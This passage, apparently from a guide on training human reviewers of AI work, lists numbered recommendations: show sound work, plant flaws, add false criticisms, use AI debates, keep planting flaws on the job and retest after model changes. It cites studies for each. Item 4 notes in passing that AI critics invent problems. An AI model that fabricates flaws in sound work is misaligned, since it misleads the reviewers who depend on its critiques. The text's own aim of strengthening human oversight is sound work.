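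2. Show reviewers plenty of sound work, so that they notice when something doesn't belong. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of safe item instead of learning what threats look like, and could then search simulated baggage effectively. This could help with flaws that no trainer has thought to plant. But recognising a hairdryer in an X-ray is much easier than recognising a sound argument.

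3. Have them find and explain planted flaws in complete pieces of AI work, and record a verdict before they see an AI's criticism. Fan and Chang's students, who practised in this way, caught 61% of planted errors, compared with 51% for students who had worked without AI. This is the closest study to real review work, although the test report had 12 errors in about 1,200 words and the students took the test straight after the course. Exercises that people can't complete by copying an AI's verdict may help further, but that theory is untested.

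4. Vary the flaws, include sound work with convincing but false criticisms, and tell reviewers what they got wrong. The evidence for variety comes from 24 engineering students with a simulated spacecraft and from students searching for letters. The false criticisms are an extrapolation from the fact that AI critics invent problems. *TheoPhysEval* gives a reason to check the answer key before using it, and its problems, at least, are real research work.

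5. Let reviewers practise with AI debates, state their confidence and vote before discussing a case. Carro and colleagues' results support debate and separate votes, but their judges were members of the public who read a few hundred words about a factual question. Whether practice improves such judgements is unknown.

6. Keep planting flaws once reviewers are at work, and retrain those who miss too many. Airports already do this with professionals who search for rare and dangerous things. The main difference is in the task, since a screener looks at a picture for a few seconds, while a reviewer may spend hours on a program or a proof.

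7. Test reviewers again after several months and whenever the model changes, using mostly sound work with a few flaws. The Ugandan pupils kept most of their advantage for a year, so lasting gains are possible, but they were answering multiple-choice questions about health claims. The need to retest after a change of model comes from Stringham and colleagues, who found that most rules about one model's weaknesses were not worth following for a newer one, though they studied only school maths problems.
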